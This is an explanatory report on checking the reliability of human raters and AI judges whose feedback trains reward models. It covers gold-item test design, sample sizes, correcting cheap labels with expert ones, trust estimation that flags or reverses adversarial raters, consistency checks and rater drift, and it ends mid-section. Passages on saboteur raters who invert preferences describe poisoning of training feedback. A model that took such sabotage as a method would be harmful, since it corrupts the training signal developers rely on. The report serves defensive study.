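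A test of the mean residual must also allow for chance variation. The standard error of the mean is the spread of the residuals divided by the square root of the number of items, which for the careless rater is 2.6/√10, or about 0.8 points. With the same spread, detecting that a rater is half a point too harsh on average takes about 170 items, at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

### Finding the signal at fault

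If a rater gives a response 4 and an expert gives it 7, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. A third opinion helps show where the error is. Call the three signals A, B and C, and suppose one fails while the other two stay sound.

| What fails | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | grows | grows | unchanged |
| B | grows | unchanged | grows |
| C | unchanged | grows | grows |

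Each failure leaves a different pattern because the difference between the two sound signals doesn't change. A developer with only A and B sees only the A–B column, where a failure of A looks the same as a failure of B. With a single reference, the developer therefore has to assume that the reference is sound, or get another opinion when the residuals are large.

With three signals, a developer can also work out how noisy each one is. If their errors are independent, the variance of A − B is A's error variance plus B's. Suppose the variances are 5 for A − B, 5 for A − C and 2 for B − C. Then A's error variance is (5 + 5 − 2)/2 = 4, and B and C have error variances of 1 each. From A − B alone, the developer would know only that the error variances of A and B add up to 5.

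All of this depends on the signals failing independently. If A and B make the same mistake, the A–B gap stays small while the A–C and B–C gaps grow, exactly as if C had failed, even though C may be the only correct signal.

### How many gold items to use

Suppose a sound rater matches the gold label 90% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time. The developer is willing to flag 5% of sound raters and wants to catch 80% of poor ones. The usual approximation for the number of items is

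n = [ (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8) ]² ≈ 69

The square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong answer varies for each kind of rater. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve; the first sets the false alarm rate and the second sets the power. Because the formula divides by the gap in accuracy and then squares the result, small gaps take many items to detect. Telling 85% accuracy from 90% takes 253 items.

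Raters get whole numbers of items right, so the actual rates only come close to the targets. Flagging anyone who gets 57 or fewer right out of 69 gives a false alarm rate of 4% and a power of 75%. Raising the threshold to 58 increases the false alarm rate to 8% and the power to 84%.

The calculation also assumes that raters are sound unless there is evidence against them. Where a poor rater could do serious harm, a developer may prefer to require evidence that raters are sound. A test that passes only 5% of the 80% raters but 80% of the 90% raters needs 83 items.

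In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers' time was worth roughly $16 per judgement. At that rate, 69 reference labels cost about $1,100, and the developer can use them to test every rater. Smaller tests are cheaper but weak. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which is 20 for someone who labels 400 items. The rule comes from research on estimating quantities such as prices, and it works poorly for identifying bad raters. On 20 items, a threshold with a 4% false alarm rate catches only 37% of the poor raters in this example.

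### Testing a thousand raters

If a developer gives this test to 1,000 sound raters at a 5% false alarm rate, it will flag about 50 of them. If the workforce also includes 20 poor raters, the test will flag about 16 of those, so about three in four of the flagged raters will be sound.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each rater then has a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of wrongly flagging any rater is at most 5%. But with 69 items, the power drops to about 8%. Restoring it to 80% takes 227 items per rater according to the formula, but closer to 270 according to an exact calculation, because the normal curve is less accurate for such rare results.

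A milder remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of sound raters among those flagged. For each rater, it calculates the probability that a sound rater would do at least as badly. It ranks the raters from lowest to highest probability, compares the probability at rank k with 5% × k/1,000, and flags everyone up to the last rank where the probability is below that limit. If 100 of the 1,000 raters are poor, about 125 items per rater are enough to catch 80% of the poor raters while keeping sound raters to about 5% of those flagged. With fewer poor raters, the test needs more items per rater.

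Retesting only the flagged raters often takes fewer answers than the Bonferroni correction. Of the 50 sound raters who fail the original test, two or three will fail a second test of 69 items. Retesting them adds 3,450 answers to the original 69,000, whereas the Bonferroni correction needs at least 227,000. However, only 64% of poor raters fail both tests. The retest also has to use new items, because a sound rater who had a good reason to disagree with a gold label will disagree with it again. False alarms also build up when a developer tests a single rater every week.

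### Designing gold items

These calculations assume that raters treat gold items like any other work. Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time on ordinary items but recognises 80% of the gold items. The rater takes more care over those and gets 95% of them right. Measured accuracy on the gold items is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, and the rater will usually pass the 69-item test.

Much of the evidence that people work differently under test comes from laboratories. In an American comparison from the 1970s, most laboratories did acceptably on mailed samples they knew were tests, but many did poorly on identical samples disguised as patients' specimens. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* suggests some reasons. Laboratories may analyse a known test sample several times and report the average, but a routine sample only once. Anecdotally, some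 also pause other work and recalibrate their instruments first.

The Houston Forensic Science Center hides tests in its routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centre studied how evidence normally reaches each of its sections before creating any mock cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes the results for guns. Staff outside the firearms section fire the weapons, mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink that examiners can't see, and package everything as the police would. They aim for tests to make up 5% of the section's output, or one case a month.

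Over five and a half years, 51 of these cases produced no false matches or false exclusions. However, when two items came from different guns, the examiners answered "inconclusive" 74% of the time, and the centre counts that answer as satisfactory if the marks are poor enough to justify it. Raters who can answer "tie" or "can't tell" without penalty could avoid recorded errors in the same way, so a gold test has to count those answers too.

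One small experiment covers preference labels. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) paid 90 people to choose the safer of two responses in nine pairs, two of which were gold items. The gold items carried an instruction such as "select Response 1" for half of the people and looked like the other pairs for the rest. The table shows accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

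| Gold items | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden items separated good raters from bad ones better, as expected. But the difference between the two gaps is only four points, and with 45 people in each half and seven ordinary pairs per person, chance could easily shift it by five. The laboratory evidence is a stronger reason to hide gold items than this result.

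Raters can also adapt to a test without recognising any of its items. If a rater's effort is fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of gold items grows. Liu and colleagues analyse a rater who knows the pass mark and gets a bonus for reaching it. With a longer test, this rater can more safely work only slightly above the pass mark, which saves effort but leaves the result uncertain. In their model, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 gold items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, with certain answers and the same format as ordinary work.

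Choosing test items whose labels are certain can make the test too easy. To find gold items cheaply, Liu and colleagues pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choices on the most confident tenth of pairs matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time. These pairs are also likely to be the easiest, and almost everyone does well on an easy test. Scurich and Albright report that errors on a widely used firearms test are generally 1% or less, and that the president of the company behind it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. On a harder test the company sent out in 2023, 19.2% of answers on the three difficult bullets were false matches, while 98% of examiners got the easy bullet right.

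Gold items should therefore cover the same range of difficulty as the real work. In experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues, workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, up to 14. Gold photographs with only two or three faces would have made the workers seem more accurate than they were. To be sure of the answers to hard items, developers can pay several experts to label each one independently, or construct items whose answers they already know, as the Houston centre does when it fires two guns of the same class.

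A gold set also becomes less useful with repeated use. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that items from a small pool repeat and workers flag them. Developers can check for this by comparing each rater's accuracy on old and new gold items. A rater who does much better on the old ones has probably learned to recognise them.

Showing raters the answers uses up gold items even faster, but it can be worth it. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five remedies, including bonuses and extra pay for crowded photographs, and only gold items with immediate feedback improved the work. Their best version, which added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by 7.5% over having no such items. A developer who wants to both teach raters and test them needs a separate set of gold items for each.

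The surest way to keep raters from recognizing test items is to pick the items at random after the rater has finished. These items are ordinary work, so they already have the right format and difficulty. However, this costs more than using a shared, prepared set, which needs only 69 reference labels in total. If 1,000 raters all work on different items, testing each rater on 69 items takes 69,000 labels, or about $1.1 million at the lawyers' rate.

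### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expensive ones

Reference labels can also correct the feedback. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to estimate an average from many cheap labels and a few trusted ones:

corrected mean = (mean feedback on N items without reference labels) − (mean residual on n items with reference labels)

They call the amount subtracted the rectifier. For an average, it is simply the mean residual, so the harsh rater's scores would go up by two points. The 95% confidence interval is

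corrected mean ± 1.96 × √( variance of residuals / n + variance of feedback / N )

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 responses an average score of 7.2 out of 10. On another 200 responses, chosen at random, the judge averages 7.1 and the experts average 6.2, so the mean residual is 0.9. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.8, so the variance of the residuals is 1.6.

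| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 scores alone | 7.2 | ± 0.04 |
| Experts' 200 scores alone | 6.2 | ± 0.28 |
| Judge's scores, corrected | 6.3 | ± 0.18 |

The judge's own average looks very precise but is far too high. The corrected figure is unbiased and more precise than an average of the experts' scores alone, which would take about 476 labels to match it. It is more precise because the residuals vary less than the experts' scores, so a small sample is enough to estimate their average precisely.

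With a worse judge, the correction can make the estimate less precise. If the correlation were 0.3, the residuals would vary more than the experts' scores, and the interval would widen to ± 0.33. To prevent this, a developer can multiply the judge's scores by a weight, λ, wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 0 removes the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight depends mainly on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate, and the developer can estimate it from the items that have both scores.

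Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this weight to compare machine translation systems and test the method on six datasets. When cheap scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of their correlation with human scores. To compare two systems, the paper correlates the human and automatic score differences between them on the same text. For the single average in the example, a correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of the expert labels and one of 0.3 saves 9%. A reversed rater's scores also save labels, because squaring removes the sign of the correlation, but they get a negative weight. The estimated weight is less reliable in small samples, for which the paper offers a separate test.

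The basic method requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the same kind of work, and the judge must not have been trained on them. Raters also should not be able to tell which items the experts score. If they take extra care over those items, the mean residual on them is too small, and the correction leaves part of the bias in all the other scores. Any consistent error by the experts also passes into the corrected average.

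The correction applies to averages, so it can show that a judge overrates responses by 0.9 points on average, but not which ones. Developers can calculate a separate correction for each topic, but 200 expert labels spread over ten topics leave only 20 for each. With the numbers in the example, the interval for each topic would be about ±0.57, even with 1,000 judge scores per topic. A corrected average is also not enough for training on individual labels, which requires identifying the wrong ones.

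## Finding unreliable and adversarial raters

A developer who suspects some raters has to estimate how reliable each one is, then decide whether to keep, ignore or reverse that rater's feedback. The developer can estimate a rater's reliability by comparing their feedback with a reward from the environment, other raters' labels, a small trusted dataset, or the rater's own earlier answers.

### Checking a teacher against the environment

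In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches a robot or program learn a task and labels each action good or bad. The environment also gives a reward, but often only at the end of the task, so accurate feedback from the person can speed up learning. This setting is the most literal form of the problem because the environment's reward serves as the reference reward.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), assume that the environment's reward is correct and use it to check the comments. Their algorithm, REPaIR, records the total reward of every attempt. For each action in each situation, it finds the best total of any attempt that included the action, then rescales that number to run from 0 to 1:

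q = (best total for this action − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

Praise for the action gets a trust of q, and criticism gets 1 − q. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

In their simulation, a robot has to put four objects in one bin and two in another. It gets 100 points for stopping when the bins are right, loses 10 for stopping when they are wrong, and loses 1 for every other step, so a perfect run earns 94. If the best totals so far range from −16 to 94 and an action appeared in a run worth 92, its q is 108/110, or 0.98. With one of the study's learning algorithms, the robot keeps feedback with a trust of at least 0.35 and reverses feedback with a trust of 0.05 or less. It therefore keeps praise for this action and turns criticism into praise.

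That criticism may have been correct. Taking an object out of a bin and putting it back wastes two steps but loses only two points, so a run with this mistake still earns 92. The rule can detect a teacher who praises disastrous actions, but it can also reverse accurate criticism of small mistakes.

The researchers added REPaIR to three learning algorithms and compared each with ten versions of the same algorithm that trusted the teacher by a fixed amount. When the teacher was right in 40% of situations, REPaIR beat all ten versions of two algorithms and eight versions of the third. When the teacher was always right, REPaIR did worse than five of the ten versions of one algorithm and six of another. They also tested REPaIR on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup, with a camera system as the teacher. The gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of positions.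 The arm scored highest with REPaIR, but with only five runs of each method, the difference was not statistically significant.

REPaIR judges feedback one situation at a time. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, instead estimate one number for each teacher, the probability C that a comment is right. They compare the comments with what the agent has learned so far about which actions work. If P is the current probability that an action is the best one available, then

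C = (P × approvals + (1 − P) × rejections) / (approvals + rejections)

For example, if P is 0.9 and a teacher has approved the action eight times and rejected it twice, C is (7.2 + 0.2)/10, or 0.74. The algorithm recalculates P with the new C, repeats, and averages C over the situations the agent encounters.

In a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose true values of C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the algorithm's estimates of C converged to the true values for all eight. A teacher who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the algorithm learned to reverse the first teacher's comments. Assuming C = 0.8 for every teacher severely harmed learning when the assumption was wrong. Yamagata and colleagues add that a low C may also mean the designers wrote the wrong reward function, so a manager should check the reward before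 replacing the teacher.

Methods for learning from a single noisy teacher have continued to improve. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning from feedback with up to 40% noise in three domains. If the errors are random, 40% noise still leaves most of the feedback correct, but an adversary could make most of it wrong.

### Estimating the raters and the labels together

Most language-model tasks have no reward from the environment, but developers often have several raters' labels for the same item. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard way to use such labels in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, researchers have since applied their model to astronomical images and to the error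 rates of bioinformatics programs.

The model represents each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater assigns each label to items with a given true label. This matrix describes an overcautious rater.

| True label | Rater says "harmful" | Rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Safe | 40% | 60% |

This rater's "safe" label is strong evidence that a response is safe, because the rater gives it to safe responses 12 times as often as to harmful ones. The "harmful" label is weaker evidence, because the rater gives it to harmful responses only 2.4 times as often as to safe ones. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

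Nobody knows the true labels or the matrices at the start, so the method estimates them in alternation:

1. Use the current matrices to calculate the probability of each true label for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate every rater's matrix.

Suppose raters A, B and C label 100 responses. A and B agree on 80 of them, and C answers at random. A majority vote gives the first set of labels, half of them "harmful". A and B each match the majority 90% of the time, and C matches it 60% of the time. C appears better than a coin flip because its vote decides the majority whenever A and B disagree.

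Now take a response that A and C call harmful and B calls safe. With equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- truly harmful: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054
- truly safe: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036

The probability that the response is harmful is therefore 0.054/0.090, or 60%. Here is the same calculation for every combination of votes.

| Votes | Responses | Chance harmful, by majority vote | Chance harmful, after step 1 |
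|---|---|---|---|
| All say harmful | 20 | 100% | 99% |
| A and B harmful, C safe | 20 | 100% | 98% |
| A and B disagree, C harmful | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| A and B disagree, C safe | 10 | 0% | 40% |
| A and B safe, C harmful | 20 | 0% | 2% |
| All say safe | 20 | 0% | 1% |

Step 2 adds up these probabilities. The expected number of harmful responses is still 50, and C called 26.2 of them harmful, so C's accuracy on harmful responses falls from 60% to 52%. A's and B's accuracies barely change and are now 89%. After a second round, C's accuracy is 51%, and C's vote has hardly any effect.

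Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it can produce wrong results. If B had copied every answer from A, the two would have agreed on all 100 responses, and the method would have rated both as nearly perfect. The sign-reversal problem also applies, because swapping "harmful" and "safe" throughout fits the votes equally well, and only the initial majority vote favours one version. Gold items help with both problems. The developer fixes their probabilities at 0% or 100% in step 1, which lowers the estimated accuracy of raters who copy each other's mistakes on those items.

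### Weighting sources by a trusted dataset

When each rater labels different items, the developer can't compare their labels directly. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) instead compares each source with a small trusted dataset. A source can be a rater, a labelling company or a hospital. The method doesn't require most sources to be honest.

The method compares a source's data with the trusted data by measuring models' errors on each, rather than by comparing individual labels. If the two datasets are alike, a model's error rate should be about the same on both. The *discrepancy* d is the largest difference in average error between the two datasets for any model of the chosen kind. If a source has reversed its labels, a good model will make few errors on the trusted data and many on the source's data, so d will be large.

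The developer then chooses a weight w for each source, with the weights adding up to 1, to minimise

Σ w_i × d_i + λ × √( Σ w_i² / m_i )

where m is the number of labels from each source. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight over many labels, which reduces random error, and λ sets the balance. The formula comes from an upper limit on the final model's error, which rises both with the weighted discrepancy and with the second term.

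Take three sources with 1,000 labels each and discrepancies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50.

| λ | Source 1 (d = 0.05) | Source 2 (d = 0.10) | Source 3 (d = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| 29 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by testing the resulting models on the trusted data. In their experiments, the method beat both training on all the data and training on the trusted data alone, for every type and amount of corruption they tried.

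The weights can't be negative, so this method discards a reversed rater's labels, even though they contain information. It can also penalise honest raters for working on different material. If the trusted dataset contains only cooking questions, an expert who labels legal questions may have a large discrepancy without making any mistakes. Chance also adds to every discrepancy, because d is the largest gap over many models and each gap is estimated from a limited sample. On 100 trusted items, for example, the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 20% of the time has a standard error of four percentage points.

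### Trust that can turn negative

In TriTrust-PBRL, Hosseini and colleagues estimate a signed trust value for each rater while training the reward model. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a robot or program learns from choices between pairs of its attempts. The trust value is the rater's reliability β in the Bradley–Terry formula, where it multiplies the difference between the two attempts' scores.

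The scores r come from one reward model that all raters share. Training adjusts r and every β at the same time to make the observed choices more probable. For each pair, the push on a rater's β is

(y − σ(β × Δr)) × Δr

where Δr is r(A) − r(B), and y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. The part in brackets is the difference between what the rater did and what the formula predicted.

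Suppose Δr is 2 and the rater's current β is 0.5. The formula predicts that the rater will choose A with probability σ(1), or about 73%. The average update to β depends on how often the rater actually chooses A.

| Rater | Chooses A | Average push at β = 0.5 | Average push at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (true β = 1) | 88% | +0.30 | +0.76 |
| Random (true β = 0) | 50% | −0.46 | 0 |
| Adversarial (true β = −1) | 12% | −1.22 | −0.76 |

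The reliable rater's β rises. The random rater's β shrinks to zero and stays there, so that rater's choices stop affecting the scores. The adversary's β turns negative, so when the adversary chooses B over A, that choice counts as evidence for A.

All of this assumes that A is the better attempt. If the scores are inverted, the same updates raise trust in the adversaries and reverse the honest raters' feedback. In TriTrust-PBRL every rater starts with equal trust and every attempt starts with a score of zero, so the first update works like a vote. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with starting from large random scores, in 200 simulated runs for each group of raters. The table gives the share of runs in which the final scores were not inverted.

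| Raters | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversary | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversaries | 0% | 62.5% |

With large random scores, the raters who happen to agree with them gain trust first, whether they are honest or adversarial. This version therefore sometimes succeeds against three adversaries by chance, but it is not reliable.

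A second experiment covered all 66 ways of dividing ten raters into reliable, random and adversarial. The scores were correct about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, correct about half the time when the numbers were equal, and inverted when adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Random raters had little effect, so reliable raters can be a minority as long as they outnumber the adversaries.

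*Intermittent adversaries* are harder to exploit. With three reliable raters and a fourth who reversed half of the choices at random, the scores were still correct in every run, but the fourth rater's trust settled near zero. When that rater reversed only a quarter of the choices, trust ended slightly above zero. A single trust value per rater can't represent someone who is reliable on most topics and hostile on one.

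The researchers also trained simulated robots with three reliable raters and one who was always adversarial. Each rater judged different pairs, so the raters' choices couldn't be combined by voting on each pair. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which uses the same learning system but trusts all raters equally, had a success rate near zero. RIME, which filters out individual choices that look wrong, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and no other preference-based method exceeded 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater was random instead of adversarial.

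A rater who is always adversarial can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable raters, two random ones and an adversary produced a score of 533. Replacing the adversary with a third random rater reduced the score to 263. This pattern appeared in three of the four matched groups, with five runs each, but had faded by 3,000 comparisons. In another test on this task, a version of the Dawid–Skene approach levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL, and later fell to about 700.

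These conditions favour signed trust because the adversaries were simulated, they reversed their preferences consistently, and the honest side was always larger. RIME was also designed for scattered errors, not for a rater who reverses every preference. The proof that preference data determine the scores and reliabilities, apart from the sign, requires raters to share some pairs, but the simulated raters shared none and were connected only through the shared reward model.

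### What a few trusted comparisons would add

Hosseini and colleagues leave trusted outside information to future work, but a rough calculation shows that they would need little of it to determine whether the learned scores are upside down. Suppose the scores rank 80% of pairs correctly, or 20% if they are upside down, and a trusted expert is right 90% of the time. The expert then agrees with the scores on 74% of pairs if they are the right way up and 26% if they are not. If the developer asks for 21 comparisons and follows the majority, the orientation will be right about 99% of the time. If the scores are upside down, reversing them and every trust value should correct even the runs with three adversaries.

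Adding the 21 comparisons to the training data as if they came from one more rater would be less effective, because the adversaries would still outnumber the honest raters at the start. The developer should also check early whether the scores are reversed, because a robot trained on reversed scores practises the wrong behaviour and the raters then spend their time comparing bad attempts.

Twenty-one comparisons are only enough to answer one question about the whole group. Checking whether a particular rater is careless takes several dozen gold items, and checking whether a rater is hostile on one topic takes enough trusted items on that topic.

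### A minority view can look like a fault

Raters can also disagree with the reference for good reasons. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer detailed answers to medical questions, while 30 consistently prefer short ones because they find long answers hard to use. The shared scores will favour detailed answers, and the method of Hosseini and colleagues will give the 30 people negative trust. Training will then count each of their votes for a short answer as a vote for a long one. The method of Konstantinov and Lampert might ignore these people, which is less bad than reversing their votes.

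The objection is strongest when a minority disagrees across most items. Raters who differ from the majority on only a few topics keep positive trust and are outvoted on those topics. The objection also doesn't apply much to mathematics or code, where preferring a wrong answer is a mistake.

A second possibility is that raters share the same values but understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. The developer should resolve this kind of disagreement by rewriting the instructions, whereas if raters have different values, the developer might train separate reward models for different groups.

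A developer can separate minority views from faults by testing raters on items whose answers don't depend on values, such as factual errors or clear violations of the instructions. Someone who likes short answers will still notice that an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, while a rater who reverses every rating will fail. If a rater passes but disagrees on contested questions, the developer can ask for reasons before changing the rater's weight. But a careful saboteur can also pass by telling the truth about facts and lying only where people are known to differ.

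### Testing raters against themselves

A self-consistency check compares a rater's answers to the same item shown twice, or to two differently worded versions of it, so it doesn't require deciding whose view is right. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such pairs in the existing datasets PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored items out of 100.

In PRISM, researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs and found such differences in 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included. In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were all identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that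 25 of the 44 cases expressed no preference and that in 14 the person had improvised a judgement from whatever aspect came to mind. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the counts describe the kinds of inconsistency but not how common it is.

In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons on these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other wording.

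Few items in PluriHarms repeat, so to study its raters more broadly the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For every rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance of the same rater's scores on random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The ratio is a rough measure, because prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gives 10 to a request for support with self-harm and 95 to a request for self-harm methods could have a high ratio, while a rater who gives 90 to both could have a low ratio.

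They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated the prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. The researchers report this as a 13-point shift from removing inconsistent raters, but it is the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure is that filtering changes the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure may combine the two comparisons, because 17 and 11 make 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts.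 If it does, removing the less consistent half changes about 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts would change with any two halves of the raters, because the verdict changes easily for prompts with scores near 50.

The link between consistency and strictness still matters because a consistency filter makes the feedback stricter. The permissive raters it removes may have no settled opinion, or they may be drawing finer distinctions than the strict ones. Age, politics, education and the other traits in the data explained very little of the inconsistency, so at least the filter doesn't single out an obvious social group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

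Self-consistency also can't detect a determined adversary. If a rater chooses the better of two responses with probability c, and errors are independent, the rater gives the same answer twice with probability c² + (1 − c)².

| Chance of choosing the better response | Chance of giving the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% |

Checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated can't distinguish a rater who is wrong 90% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time, because both are equally consistent. Real raters also remember their earlier answers or repeat a misconception, which raises their consistency without making them more accurate. The check therefore works best together with a reference.

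| | Mostly agrees with the reference | Often departs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Probably sound | Minority view, different reading of the question, or sabotage |
| Inconsistent | Probably sound on easy items, unsettled on close ones | Careless, or no real opinion |

Repeating items is cheap because it requires no expert labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch a rater who answers at random, but not to distinguish between raters of similar consistency. If a rater gives the same answer both times on 80% of the 20 repeated items, the standard error of that rate is nine percentage points.

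## Telling a drifting rater or judge from a changing model

The checks so far treat a rater's habits as fixed, but those habits can change over weeks or months. If a model's average score falls from 7.2 to 6.8, its work could have got worse, or the rater or judge could have become stricter. A developer who guesses wrong may withdraw a model that is working well or dismiss a real decline as stricter scoring.

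A judge's verdicts can change a great deal between model versions. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had several versions of the same commercial models review identical conference papers under identical instructions. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, the share of papers with an accepting score fell by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn papers. Between two Gemini versions, it fell by 53 points on 60 papers. No paper moved up in either comparison. From the scores alone, the papers would seem to have become much worse.

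### How exam boards measure severity

Educational testing met this problem long before AI did, because exam boards have to compare students whom different people mark on different days. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. For each pair of neighbouring marks, k − 1 and k, it says

log( P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1) ) = ability − item difficulty − rater severity − step k

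The last term allows some marks to be harder to reach than others, whoever is marking. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by e, about 2.7. So if a student has an even chance of getting a 4 rather than a 3 from one marker, that chance falls to 27% with a marker one unit more severe.

Researchers track drift by estimating each rater's severity separately for each hour, day or marking session. Estimates for short periods are noisy, so *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* assumes that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to their severity in the previous one. The model also estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change between periods, which is near zero for a steady rater and larger for one who drifts.

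The formula contains only differences, so the data must link raters and periods. If one person marks all the January essays and another marks all the June essays, a harsher second marker and a weaker group of June students would explain lower June marks equally well. Double scoring, in which two people mark the same essay, shows how severe they are relative to each other, but not whether both have become harsher together. Detecting that requires marking old essays again.

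Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, used repeated material to measure drift in a medical school's clinical exam. Examiners watched students perform tasks and scored each performance from 6 to 27 points. Between the live students they also scored recorded performances, and a given recording came early in the session for some examiners and late for others. The recordings averaged 19.9 points early and 18.6 late. Since the recordings didn't change, the examiners must have become stricter.

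Scores across the whole exam showed no statistically significant trend, probably because differences between students hid the drift. It was only about a third of a standard deviation, but 24% of performances were close enough to a pass mark for 1.3 points to change the result. Yeates and colleagues found no clear effect of one student's performance on the next student's score, a dependence that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) says the usual models ignore.

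Human raters don't drift in a consistent direction. Of two earlier studies of clinical exams, one found examiners growing more lenient and the other found them growing stricter, but neither had recordings, so neither could rule out a change in the students. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* covers 104 raters and 59,899 candidates in a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019, and found that the raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found drift in both directions in essay scoring, but the total effect was less than one point on test scales spanning more than 400.

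### A new reviewer hides an improvement

Scores can also shift when the raters change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. Reviewer A worked throughout, while reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

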